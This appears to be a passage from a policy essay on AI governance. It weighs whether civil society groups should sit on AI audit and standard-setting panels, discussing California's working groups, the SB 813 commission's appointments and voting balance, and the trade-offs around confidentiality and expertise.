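The best argument for including civil society is still that deciding how much risk is acceptable involves values. If only developers and auditors decide, people with a commercial interest in AI make that judgement for everyone else. California's signed law comes close to this because it guarantees places in its working groups to safety experts and engineers from AI companies, but not to consumer groups or unions.

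Outside groups can also contribute their own information, as Partnership Africa Canada did on Brazil's diamond trade. Similarly, a worried employee at an AI company might approach a campaign group before going to a government office. But a group that joins a confidential panel could lose its freedom to investigate and publish.

Some of the objections to giving civil society a seat on the panel are practical. Many campaign groups have no one who can interpret a model's test results, and each extra person with access adds to the risk of a leak. The groups with this expertise tend to be those that already test models and need the developers' cooperation. Giving one of them the seat would add expertise to the panel, but the group might not represent the public independently.

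A seat can also give a group less influence than it appears to, depending on who controls the appointment. In the draft of SB 813 that the committee considered in July 2026, the governor would have appointed five of the seven commissioners, including those for civil society and workers. Encode, an advocacy group, objected that this gave one branch of government too much influence, and the bill's author agreed to let the legislature's leaders fill those two seats. Even then, the members for civil society, workers and academia would have been one vote short of a majority, as would the two business members and the accountant. If each of these groups of three had voted together, the Attorney General would have cast the deciding vote whenever they disagreed.

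On balance, civil society groups should have seats on bodies that set standards or judge whether a company's promise is adequate, with public funding for technical advice and the right to publish a dissent. The case for including them on the team that inspects servers and reads logs is much weaker. Members of the deciding board need a reliable account of what happened, but they do not need access to the model itself. They should be able to have the auditor investigate further questions, because otherwise whoever chooses the evidence will strongly influence the verdict.
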